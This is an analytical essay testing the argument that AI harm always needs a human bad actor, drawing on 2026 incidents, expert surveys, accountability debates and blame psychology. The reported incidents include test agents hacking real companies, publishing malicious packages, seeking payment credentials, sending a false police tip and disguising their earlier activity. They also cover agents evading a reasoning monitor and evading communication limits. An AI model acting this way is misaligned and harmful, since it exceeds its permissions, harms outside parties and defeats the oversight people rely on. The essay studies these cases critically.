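It can even be unclear what it would mean for an AI to do as it is told. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a research scenario in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety test after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. Claude disobeyed an instruction but arguably followed its training, because Anthropic had trained it to "do the right thing". The researchers designed the scenario to produce this sort of conflict, so it provides little evidence of how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

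Models usually stay within their instructions. In 112 of the institute's 122 runs, nobody found an agent going beyond the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested four leading models as coding assistants and found no confirmed case of them sabotaging safety research. The first premise is therefore a decent rule of thumb, but the tool argument works only if the premise holds without exception, or at least whenever the stakes are high.

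### The reply that people set it up

Defenders of the tool argument have a good answer to these incidents, which is that people made every one of them possible. Ahmed (2026), in *Going rogue*, a column in Fortune, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of the Anthropic case that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Seth's complaint was mainly about language. He thinks that phrases such as "going rogue" make it harder to control AI. Ahmed adds that they are convenient for the companies, because human responsibility seems to fade if the public believes that agents act autonomously. (Whether people remain morally responsible is a separate question from what caused the harm.)

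The reports contain plenty of support for this reply. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) noted that it did not tell the agents to avoid the internet. Some of its task descriptions contained errors that made the challenge look impossible within the rules. Anthropic also ran its models without the usual safeguards, and it believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

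But the set-up cannot be the whole explanation, because different models behaved differently in similar conditions. The institute ran Claude Mythos 5 in 43 of its 122 tests, and the model took unsanctioned action in nine of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. If open internet access and missing filters were enough to cause the behaviour, it should have been more evenly spread across the models. These numbers are small, and the runs were not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. But Anthropic's own comparison also found a difference between models. In a simulated copy of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models about 30 percent of the time. The people and the set-up were the same, so the difference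 must come from the models.

Seth was also speaking in early August, before Anthropic withdrew its first explanation. His description still fits part of what happened, since people had told the agents to attack something, though not those companies.

A bigger problem is that the reply, even if entirely correct, conflicts with the tool argument's conclusion that serious harm needs a bad actor. If the configuration error, the missing filters and the careless wording explain everything the agents did, then people caused the break-ins, but none of them intended to break into a real company. The defenders have kept the first premise by describing harm that had no bad actor.

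### Harm without feelings

The second premise is that AI has no will or feelings and so no motive. People may mean that it has no conscious desires, which we can grant for the sake of argument. But a chess program without conscious desires still takes its opponent's queen, because it has an objective in the sense that it selects moves that lead towards winning. The DeepMind definition of misalignment likewise does not require the system to be conscious or malicious.

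An objective can also produce behaviour that looks like a motive. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of secret information. To do this, it needed an account on a public software site, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It had no greed and no use for money beyond that purchase. AI safety researchers call this general pattern *instrumental convergence*. Systems with very different objectives tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, because these help with almost any objective.

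The five podcast guests who argued from evolution said that humans seek dominance because natural selection favoured it, and that nobody has to build that drive into a machine. This is a reasonable objection to films in which robots hate people. It is a weaker objection to instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on an inherited drive. One guest in the same collection took a middle position, saying that an instinct for self-preservation is not inevitable in an advanced AI and depends on its designers' choices.

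Anthropic found no evidence in its incidents of goals beyond the assigned task, and a defender could fairly cite this in support of the second premise. Yet 15 outside systems installed the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. So the premise may be true and still offer little protection. But an agent that is reckless about finishing a narrow task is very different from one that displaces humanity, which is what 12 of the podcast guests feared. The incidents make the mechanism more credible, but they don't show how much harm it could cause.

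### The off switch

People can nearly always switch off today's AI systems once they know they should, but it is hard to know in time. The institute's case was partly a success, because its staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the alert came on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. Nobody was watching the test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic.

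Other cases took much longer. The model sent the false murder tip on 18 July, and according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". One of Anthropic's four hacking incidents took place in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) adds in its headline that two of the three companies affected by the first incidents did not notice them. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so by the time anyone learned of the runs, they had ended and could no longer be switched off.

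Switching off a system also does not undo what it has done. Ending the Mythos 5 run would not have removed the malicious package from the 15 systems that had already installed it.

Better monitoring would help, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch and block this kind of behaviour. Another of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the monitor treated that description as true.

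None of this involves a system that resists being switched off. In theory many systems would have a reason to resist, since an agent cannot complete its task once it is switched off. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of the podcast's most pessimistic guests, argues that a self-modifying system could always store parts of its code elsewhere. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of such resistance. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four cases, and in one of them the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort the task. The institute's agent did edit its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public, but that is closer to concealment than to resisting shutdown. So the evidence against the third premise mostly shows that detection is slow, and the case for active resistance still rests on forecasts about more capable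 systems.

### Experts and the off switch

Many AI experts also accept the third premise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 people with training or experience in machine learning rated their agreement with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 35 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 37 percent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own. People who held one of these beliefs tended to hold the other, and also to think that others overstate catastrophic risk. Field calls this set of beliefs the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with a view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

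The survey also asked how well respondents knew terms from AI safety research, including "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

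That could be right, but the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about controlling AI are more likely to read about scalable oversight. Similarly, people who know the technical terms of astrology are more likely to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. A sceptic could also use the same survey to argue the opposite, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

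The way Field recruited participants makes the gap look larger. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the study. They averaged 1.29 on the question about turning AI off, where 1 means strong disagreement, so hardly any of them can have agreed. They were only about 9 percent of respondents, but they could be a large share of the few people who knew the term. Field's percentages fit about 3 of 20 people agreeing among those who knew the term, and 27 of 66 among those who did not. If eight of those 20 were safety researchers and none of the eight agreed, the rate among the other 12 was 25 percent. That is still below 41 percent, but with groups this small, a couple of different answers would change the result. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted took part.

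In a small experiment that was also part of the study, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced AI or other new technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about blocking malicious use. None of the texts changed opinions much. If ignorance were the main reason people trust the off switch, reading the arguments should have made more of a difference. But people learn little about a subject from a few minutes with an excerpt, so this result doesn't rule out Field's explanation. The survey is better evidence that beliefs about tools and off switches go together than that learning about AI safety would change them.

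### If every premise were true

Even if AI systems do exactly what people tell them, want nothing, and stop as soon as someone presses a button, it does not follow that serious harm requires a person who intends it. The argument also needs a premise like "people never give a harmful instruction unless they mean to cause the harm", which is plainly false. The Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home-care hours had no will of its own, and nobody had to wish disabled people ill for it to cut their care. A system that does exactly what it is told will also carry out mistaken instructions, and an off switch does not help if the person in charge of it thinks that everything is working.

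The same goes for structural risk. Four companies that release hospital software too early, each because it fears competition from the other three, may all have products that follow instructions and staff who mean well. Four of the podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues placed on the optimistic side came close to this view when they dismissed AI takeover as speculative but worried that AI inside ordinary institutions would amplify bias, misinformation and unemployment. Some of these harms come from misuse, but a biased lending system or a lost job usually doesn't.

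A defender can repair the argument by limiting it to catastrophes. They could say that mistakes tend to be local and people correct them, whereas someone who wants to kill thousands of people will look for the most effective way to do it. This version is much more plausible, and the record so far gives it some support, since the false tip went into a spam folder and the institute's investigation has found no real-world harm. But it also assumes that unintended harm stays small as AI systems become more capable and people give them more to do. Three of the podcast guests argued that the damage a system can do when it fails grows with its capability. UK AISI itself wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier.

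People who doubt the danger of rogue AI can still worry about something other than bad actors. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert answered that people think it comes from rogue AI, when the real danger is structural harm that accumulates slowly. The expert's examples were fake news that undermines a common view of the world, automation that increases inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation.

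## The case for holding people responsible, and which people

The claim that people are behind every AI harm could be about causes or about duties. As a claim about causes, it means that whenever an AI system does damage, something a person intended or did explains it. As a claim about duties, it means that some person or institution must answer for the damage by explaining what happened, paying for it or putting it right.

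People often confuse the claim about duties with the causal claim, but the first can be true when the second is false. In many places the law makes a dog's owner pay for a bite, even one she did nothing to provoke and could not have foreseen. A person can also cause harm without having to answer for it. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road has caused an injury but may owe nobody anything.

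The tool argument's factual premises are all about causes. The incidents of 2026 are exceptions to those premises, but they don't show that nobody should be held responsible for what AI systems do. The best defences of keeping humans at the centre rely mostly on the claim about duties.

### Why an AI system cannot answer

Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that AI systems cannot be responsible for what they do because they cannot form intentions, understand right and wrong, or make amends. They warn that treating an algorithm as the responsible party protects the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it. They also do not accept a system's opacity as an excuse. Investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace every cause of a failure, but they still hold people responsible for decisions about design and use.

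Their main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023 the families of patients who died sued over nH Predict, an algorithm that they say denied care physicians had approved. They allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that nH Predict was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision.

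The families blame the company for relying on a tool it allegedly knew to be faulty, and the company says its people made the decisions. Asking what the algorithm wanted could not settle this dispute. Even if the company is right, that does not establish which of its people should be held responsible. In any such system, a reviewer with hundreds of cases may simply approve what the software suggests, and the manager who set the workload would then deserve more of the blame.

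### Present harms and the companies behind them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who rejected the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that ignoring "active harms right now" was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

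On 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Mitchell and her co-authors Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major issued a formal response. They argued that the harms of AI already exist and come from the actions of people and companies deploying automated systems. They said regulators should therefore address those practices, and make companies open about and accountable for their systems, instead of worrying about imagined digital minds.

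Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter's narrative benefited FLI's supporters. The Musk Foundation was FLI's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. That is a reason to examine the letter carefully, but it has no bearing on whether a pause was a good idea.

This position holds people responsible without reducing AI danger to misuse. A company that sells a system with a racist or sexist bias usually isn't trying to discriminate, so there may be no bad actor, but the company should still answer for the result. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors left out systems that act against their makers' intentions, on the grounds that such harms were imaginary and others were real.

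That reason is weaker now. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents got around restrictions on communicating with each other by using an old wiki.

The 2023 reply also assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. This is plausible for legislators, who have little time, but less so for the public. In Clearer Thinking's survey, Americans who worried more about one AI danger tended to worry more about the others.

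### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are among the best-known defenders of a human-centred view, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", which is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean harmless. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they add that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

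They think who should act depends on the kind of risk. They give developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use) the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and expect market pressure to supply much of the incentive and regulation to fill the gaps. Their evidence is that carelessness hurt companies in the self-driving car industry. The cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell the unit whose engineers had switched off the emergency brake. However, Uber's setback came after somebody had died, and this kind of correction offers little protection against a disaster so large that nobody could learn from it afterwards.

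"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against misuse should be email filters, browsers and staff training, rather than the developer or the model. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a criminal trying to steal passwords.

They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They are also sceptical of the well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources to make them. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would soon be sent back for repair, long before anyone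 trusted it with more important decisions.

The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument. The agents misbehaved in tests, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor expected developers to find such problems. But the argument depends on tests being safe, and these were not, because the agents misbehaved on other people's real computers.

The essay's most useful practical point is that many defences work whatever the cause. A hospital with a well-protected network is safer from both a criminal's agent and a security company's agent that oversteps its task. But a strong outer defence does little against an agent if the hospital has given it passwords.

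In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), the two object to government limits on which models companies may release, partly because the burden falls on toolmakers and not on "the malicious actors who cause harm". They would rather spend money on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for instance, pay for security testing of schools and hospitals, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology materials.

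This essay counts the companies among those "not directly responsible for the harms in question", but later calls them "the companies that create these risks". Both descriptions make sense for misuse, where a company supplies the means and someone else commits the crime. For accidents, though, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves hold developers and deployers primarily responsible. An argument about release limits that considers only misuse therefore understates the developer's share of responsibility.

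### Sentences without people in them

When an official writes that "AI makes a decision", readers cannot tell who chose the training data, who set the threshold or who acted on the output. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws use "decide" only for people and institutions, and verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software. A law that now refers to AI verifying someone's identity would instead name the contractor that runs the face-matching algorithm, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match.

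Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue", calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The article also reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down, so people can reject the word without thinking the agents are harmless.

Naming the contractor and the developer is good practice in a report, whatever one thinks about AI risk. But Brookings also states that AI systems do not choose their objectives, which is true only of the overall task. When Claude Mythos 5 looked for a phone number to open an email account, no person had chosen that step. The verbs "classify" and "rank" do not describe what it did. A report could still avoid human-like language by stating both what the company allowed the model to do and what requests the model then sent. Experiments would be needed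 to show whether human-like wording changes whom readers blame.

### Which people

"People are responsible" gives a government very little to work with until it specifies the people. The hospital attack could lead to at least five of them:

| Who | What they might have done | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal | Ordered the attack | Prosecution, suspended accounts, stronger network defences |
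| A careless user | Gave the agent an old list of addresses | Training, warnings, a compulsory check before the agent acts |
| A developer | Sold an agent that oversteps its task | Testing, redesign, recall |
| An employer | Gave the agent more access than the job needed | Limited permissions, monitoring |
| A state | Attacked another country's hospitals, or failed to protect its own | Sanctions and treaties, or courts and elections |

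"Bad actor" usually means a criminal or a hostile state. Few people would use it for a hospital manager who bought software in a hurry, or for a developer who skipped a test. A speaker who promises to keep AI away from bad actors can therefore sound tough on human responsibility while leaving out most of the people who might be responsible for harm.

Blame can also fall too heavily on the ordinary user. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, point to the line under ChatGPT's answers warning that it can make mistakes and that people should check important information. In one study they cite, AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time, and assistants make such errors in a confident tone. The reminder is sensible, but it makes each reader responsible for catching errors that the company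 knows about. Maitra and colleagues don't excuse users altogether, and they agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI.

Killoran and Park suggest using the public's complaints to work out where to look for the responsible party. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the designers explained too little. "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that an institution gave the software too much authority. "The system put lives at risk" suggests that someone crossed a moral line. This is a reasonable way to start an investigation, but Killoran and Park do not test whether such complaints lead to the right party. A patient may not know that a hospital changed the software's settings, and would then blame the designer for the hospital's decision.

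### What AI companies write

AI companies publish a great deal about responsibility. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 25 from each company. The researchers collected them by July 2025, searching each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". Two of the researchers read samples separately and compared results to develop a list of themes, and one of them then applied the list to all 75 documents.

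The companies present safety as a duty they share with users, governments and civil society. They are much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. In one document, Google puts companies and developers "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". This is a real commitment to prevention, but it also places companies on the opposite side from the people who cause harm. In the same document, Google advises governments to be cautious about liability because the wrong rules "might place unfair blame".

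However, the documents also describe risks that do not involve misuse. Google gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet because its only objective is to remove visible dirt, and Anthropic mentions models that generate text expressing a desire for power.

The study interprets texts and does not count how often the companies discuss misuse compared with other failures. A company is also unlikely to say in a blog post what it would owe to victims. Its contracts and court filings would be better evidence, but De and colleagues did not analyse those. Even these critics sometimes use the vocabulary of misuse. In explaining their search terms, they write that "safety" and "harm" refer to "preventing abuse or misuse of AI".

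### Whom the public would put in charge

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans online in August 2025. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios about Waso, an invented chatbot. About half read only what the user was doing, such as cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to imagine what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, which in this example was that Waso recommended a recipe with nuts.

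At the end everyone answered an open question about who should address the potential harms of generative AI:

| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| End users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

People could name several, and 29.5 percent wanted a joint effort. One participant's reason for choosing the companies was "They built it."

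When participants had to imagine a failure themselves, 27.8 percent described poor output and 26.7 percent described made-up information. They rarely mentioned malicious use, although it is common in reported incidents. The study's design explains some of this, which weakens the result as evidence against the idea that the public thinks mainly of bad actors. Most scenarios asked people to picture themselves using Waso, and as Li and colleagues acknowledge, few people imagine themselves as the culprit. The sample was also unusual, since about 85 percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a Pew study.

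People's answers about who should act do not show whom they blame. Nobody expects criminals to "address" the harms of AI, so someone who thinks criminals cause all of them would still name the government. One participant did more or less that, calling for strong regulation to stop people using AI "to steal, scam, cheat". Li and colleagues also cite earlier research with different results. In one survey, Americans gave more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations, and in another study, people mostly blamed developers or users for algorithmic harm. The Waso survey is best read as evidence that people can agree on who has to act whether or not they blame bad actors.

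### Guns, bridges and tomatoes

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is the familiar form of an older philosophical position, that technology is neutral and only its users are good or bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a careful version in a 2014 essay that takes its title from the slogan. He argued that values belong to people and nobody can find them in an object. His main opponent was the political theorist Langdon Winner, who had argued in a 1980 essay that artefacts can have politics.

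Winner's most famous example was a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, built under the planner Robert Moses. Buses could not pass beneath them, and Winner wrote that Moses intended this, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers off the island's beaches. Pitt replied that anyone who inspects a bridge will find its height and materials, and that any prejudice was Moses's own. Historians have since disputed the story, partly because the rules already barred buses from those roads.

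Another of Winner's examples matters more here because it has no equivalent of Moses. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. Winner reported that the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late 1970s. He did not think anybody had plotted against small farmers or farm workers, but the machine's design still affected who lost their living.

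Pitt could accept all of this. He denied that objects contain values, but their design can still greatly affect what happens. The gun slogan persuades people by confusing having no values with making no difference. A gun has no wish to kill, but its magazine affects how many people a murderer can shoot, and a safety catch may affect whether a child who finds it survives. A pistol that fires when dropped can kill without anyone pulling the trigger, and most people would then blame the manufacturer.

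The same applies to AI products. Brookings notes that realistic voices and named personas make people trust a chatbot more and encourage them to overshare or rely on it too heavily. Maitra and colleagues observe that chatbots suggest follow-up questions to keep people engaged. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can build a model, or a computer, that is impossible to misuse. Nobody can build a car that is impossible to crash either, yet safety is now considered partly the carmaker's job. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people did not see it that way in the early decades of motoring.

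Unlike a gun, an AI agent also works out many of the steps of a plan for itself, including some that its user would have forbidden.

### Blaming a developer who meant well

If a court agrees that the developer should answer for what an agent did, it has to decide what a careful developer would have done differently. When the developer meant no harm, the evidence is in the system rather than in the messages, payments and motive a court would look for with a criminal. The court needs to know whether the training made the behaviour likely, whether a reasonable test would have revealed it and whether anyone knew how to prevent it. Misalignment researchers study these questions, so someone who wants to hold developers responsible has a reason to support that research, even if they dislike talk of rogue machines.

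Anthropic has given two explanations of its own hacking incidents, and they imply different faults and remedies. If the incidents were closer to operational failures, as the company first thought, they were mainly the fault of whoever left an internet connection open, and the remedy is to close it and check the others. If the model was reckless, as the company now says, closing the connection protects the next test but leaves the same recklessness in a product that customers may connect to the internet on purpose. The company is answerable either way, but for different decisions by different staff. Anthropic reran the model, which an outside investigator could not have done without the company's help.

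Lawmakers could avoid some of this difficulty by making developers pay whether or not they were careless, as the law often does with dog owners. Victims would get compensation without proving how the system failed. The developer would still have to find out how it failed before it could stop the same thing happening to someone else.

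## Why a human culprit is easier to imagine

When harm occurs, people usually want to know whether someone caused it on purpose, even though a court can make a developer pay damages without deciding that. Psychologists have found several habits of judgement that push people towards concluding that harm was intended. These habits could explain why bad actors come to mind so easily in arguments about AI, but most of the research concerns people harming people, and researchers have tested only some of the assumptions needed to extend the findings to AI.

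### Reading purpose into accidents

In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) gave adults sentences about actions that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire", and asked which interpretation fitted best. People who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often than people who could take their time. In a second study, participants described the actions in their own words and tended to treat even typical accidents, such as breaking a vase, as intentional. Rosset concluded that adults assume intention by default and need extra mental effort to judge an action accidental.

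The evidence that people assume intention by default is stronger than the evidence for Rosset's explanation of it. *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012) reports that time pressure made no difference, and that people were faster when responding to unintentional actions. In *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) showed people videos of a finger pushing down a key and told them that sometimes the person had pressed it and sometimes a mechanism had pulled the finger down. The mechanism pulled it every time, but participants called the movement intentional in 62.5 percent of trials in the laboratory and 61 percent online. Some participants had to remember six digits while they judged. Rosset's account predicts that they would call the movement intentional more often, but they did not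 do so to a statistically significant degree.

In *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues do not think people infer intention automatically. Using similar videos, they found that people looked for clues, for instance by judging a bent finger more intentional than a straight one. There does seem to be a bias, but in the finger experiments it is only 11 or 12 points above chance.

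All these experiments concern the actions of a person who is already part of the story. In the hospital case, the bias predicts that people will mistake a careless user for a criminal. If a report says that an engineer "opened the hospital's network to an AI agent", some readers will assume she meant harm. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found that people judge simple, concrete behaviour intentional whatever they know about the person's state of mind. The engineer certainly meant to type the command, and readers may easily conclude that she also meant what followed. But the bias does not explain why readers would imagine an engineer when the report mentions only a machine.

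### The chairman who did not care

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story involving a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally.

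The other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 percent said he had helped the environment intentionally, although he was just as indifferent. Knobe got a similar result when he gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care what happens to his soldiers. Across both experiments, blame for the bad side effect averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, while praise for the good one averaged 1.4. Philosophers call this asymmetry the side-effect effect.

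The Knobe effect has replicated very well. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, lists two successes, one of which found a somewhat stronger effect than the original. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports results from a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany who were given the chairman scenario; 90.5 percent called the harm intentional and 7.5 percent called the help intentional. Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Some think moral disapproval changes what people mean by "intentional", and others think people infer something further about the chairman's attitudes.

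Suppose an engineer at one of the four companies that release hospital agents too early warns the chief executive that the agent could shut down a hospital. She replies that she doesn't care and wants to launch before her rivals. If the hospital shuts down and people judge her as they judged the chairman, most will say she shut it down intentionally. They could then blame one person for a harm that competition among four firms helped cause. *The Group Knobe Effect* describes experiments in which people judged groups in much the same way, so they might blame the company as readily as its chief executive.

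The side-effect effect leads people to see unintended harm as someone's choice, often a manager's. A manager is an odd culprit for the reduction to misuse, since few people who talk about keeping AI out of the wrong hands mean the hands of the company that sells it. The effect also requires that the person knew about the harm in advance, so it does not apply to an executive who had no warning because staff never tested the agent.

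### Victims without villains

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) proposes a more general theory, that people judge right and wrong by matching events to a template with two minds, an agent who intends something and a victim who suffers. The theory draws on many earlier studies and is too broad for a single experiment to settle. It implies that harm seems incomplete to people when there is a victim but no one who intended it. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a 2025 study of how people blame owners and their property, treats it as an existing finding that seeing harm makes people look for an agent to blame.

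A patient whose ambulance has to turn back is an obvious victim, and a hacker fits the role of culprit better than an out-of-date list of addresses does. The theory therefore predicts that people will resist the explanation that the attack was a mistake and will look for somebody behind it. Under the theory, that culprit could be an AI agent instead of a human, provided people think it can intend things.

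People also judge the same damage more negatively when humans cause it than when nature does. *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) found this in four experiments, with outcomes such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill. AI is a human product whether it malfunctions or is used for a crime, so the finding predicts that both will seem worse than a storm that closes the same hospital, but not that the crime will worry people more than the malfunction. It would help explain the focus on misuse only if people think of a malfunctioning agent as something like bad weather, which these experiments did not test.

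However, they also found that participants given identical information about risk judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power. Participants' feelings about the technology affected how they interpreted the numbers, and this didn't require anyone to misuse a reactor. AI may well provoke similar feelings.

Climate change is the closest precedent for a danger that nobody intends. The psychologists Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff argued in *Climate Change and Moral Judgement* (2012) that it fails to provoke strong moral reactions, partly because nobody is trying to warm the planet. It is a side effect of driving, heating and farming, and its worst consequences are distant in time and place. They drew on research about moral judgement in general, and did not test whether people would worry more about climate change if someone were causing it on purpose.

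Knobe's participants readily condemned environmental damage that nobody wanted, but they had one man to blame, a chairman who heard a warning and said he did not care. The result therefore doesn't show that people would be as ready to condemn damage caused by a billion drivers, where nobody plays that role. Campaigners who publicise what oil companies knew decades ago are, in effect, looking for someone like the chairman to blame.

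Culprits are easier to imagine for AI than for climate change, because only a few companies build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and some of their staff have publicly warned about the dangers. The climate comparison therefore works best for structural risks that spread across many firms and users, such as a slow loss of jobs. It works badly for misalignment, because an AI system, unlike carbon dioxide, can itself look like a villain.

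### The machine as the culprit

People see minds in all sorts of things. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a 2026 review, describes a classic experiment in which viewers saw the movements of abstract shapes as intentional. According to *Sentient AI in robots and agents* (2026), people are more inclined to do this when human-like ideas come readily to mind, when they want to understand and control something uncertain, and when they want company. An AI agent that writes fluent English and does unexpected things meets at least the first two conditions. Films also provide ready-made AI characters. The truck driver who feared for his job, for example, also mentioned *Terminator*.

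Psychologists distinguish two capacities that people attribute to a mind: agency, the ability to act intentionally, and experience, the ability to feel pleasure, pain or fear. In the two-mind template, the villain mainly needs agency and the victim experience. So someone can cast an AI system as the villain while agreeing with the tool argument that it feels nothing.

How readily people see a machine as a culprit depends on the machine. *You Did That on Purpose!* tested the side-effect effect on a human, an android robot and a less human-like humanoid robot, and found it for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. A hospital agent has no face, but it may have a name and a conversational manner, so it is hard to say which robot it most resembles. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, yet often blame self-driving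 cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

### Who gets the blame for a bank hack

The best evidence on AI agents comes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). Carro and Lagnado told British and American adults about a widely used AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at an invented bank, and varied who had decided what. Participants rated the blame each party deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

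| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks the AI to make money quickly, and it chooses to hack the bank | 50 | 74 |
| The AI sets itself the goal of gaining influence and hacks the bank for money | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells a person to hack the bank, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
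| The AI asks a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack the bank | 94 | 25 |

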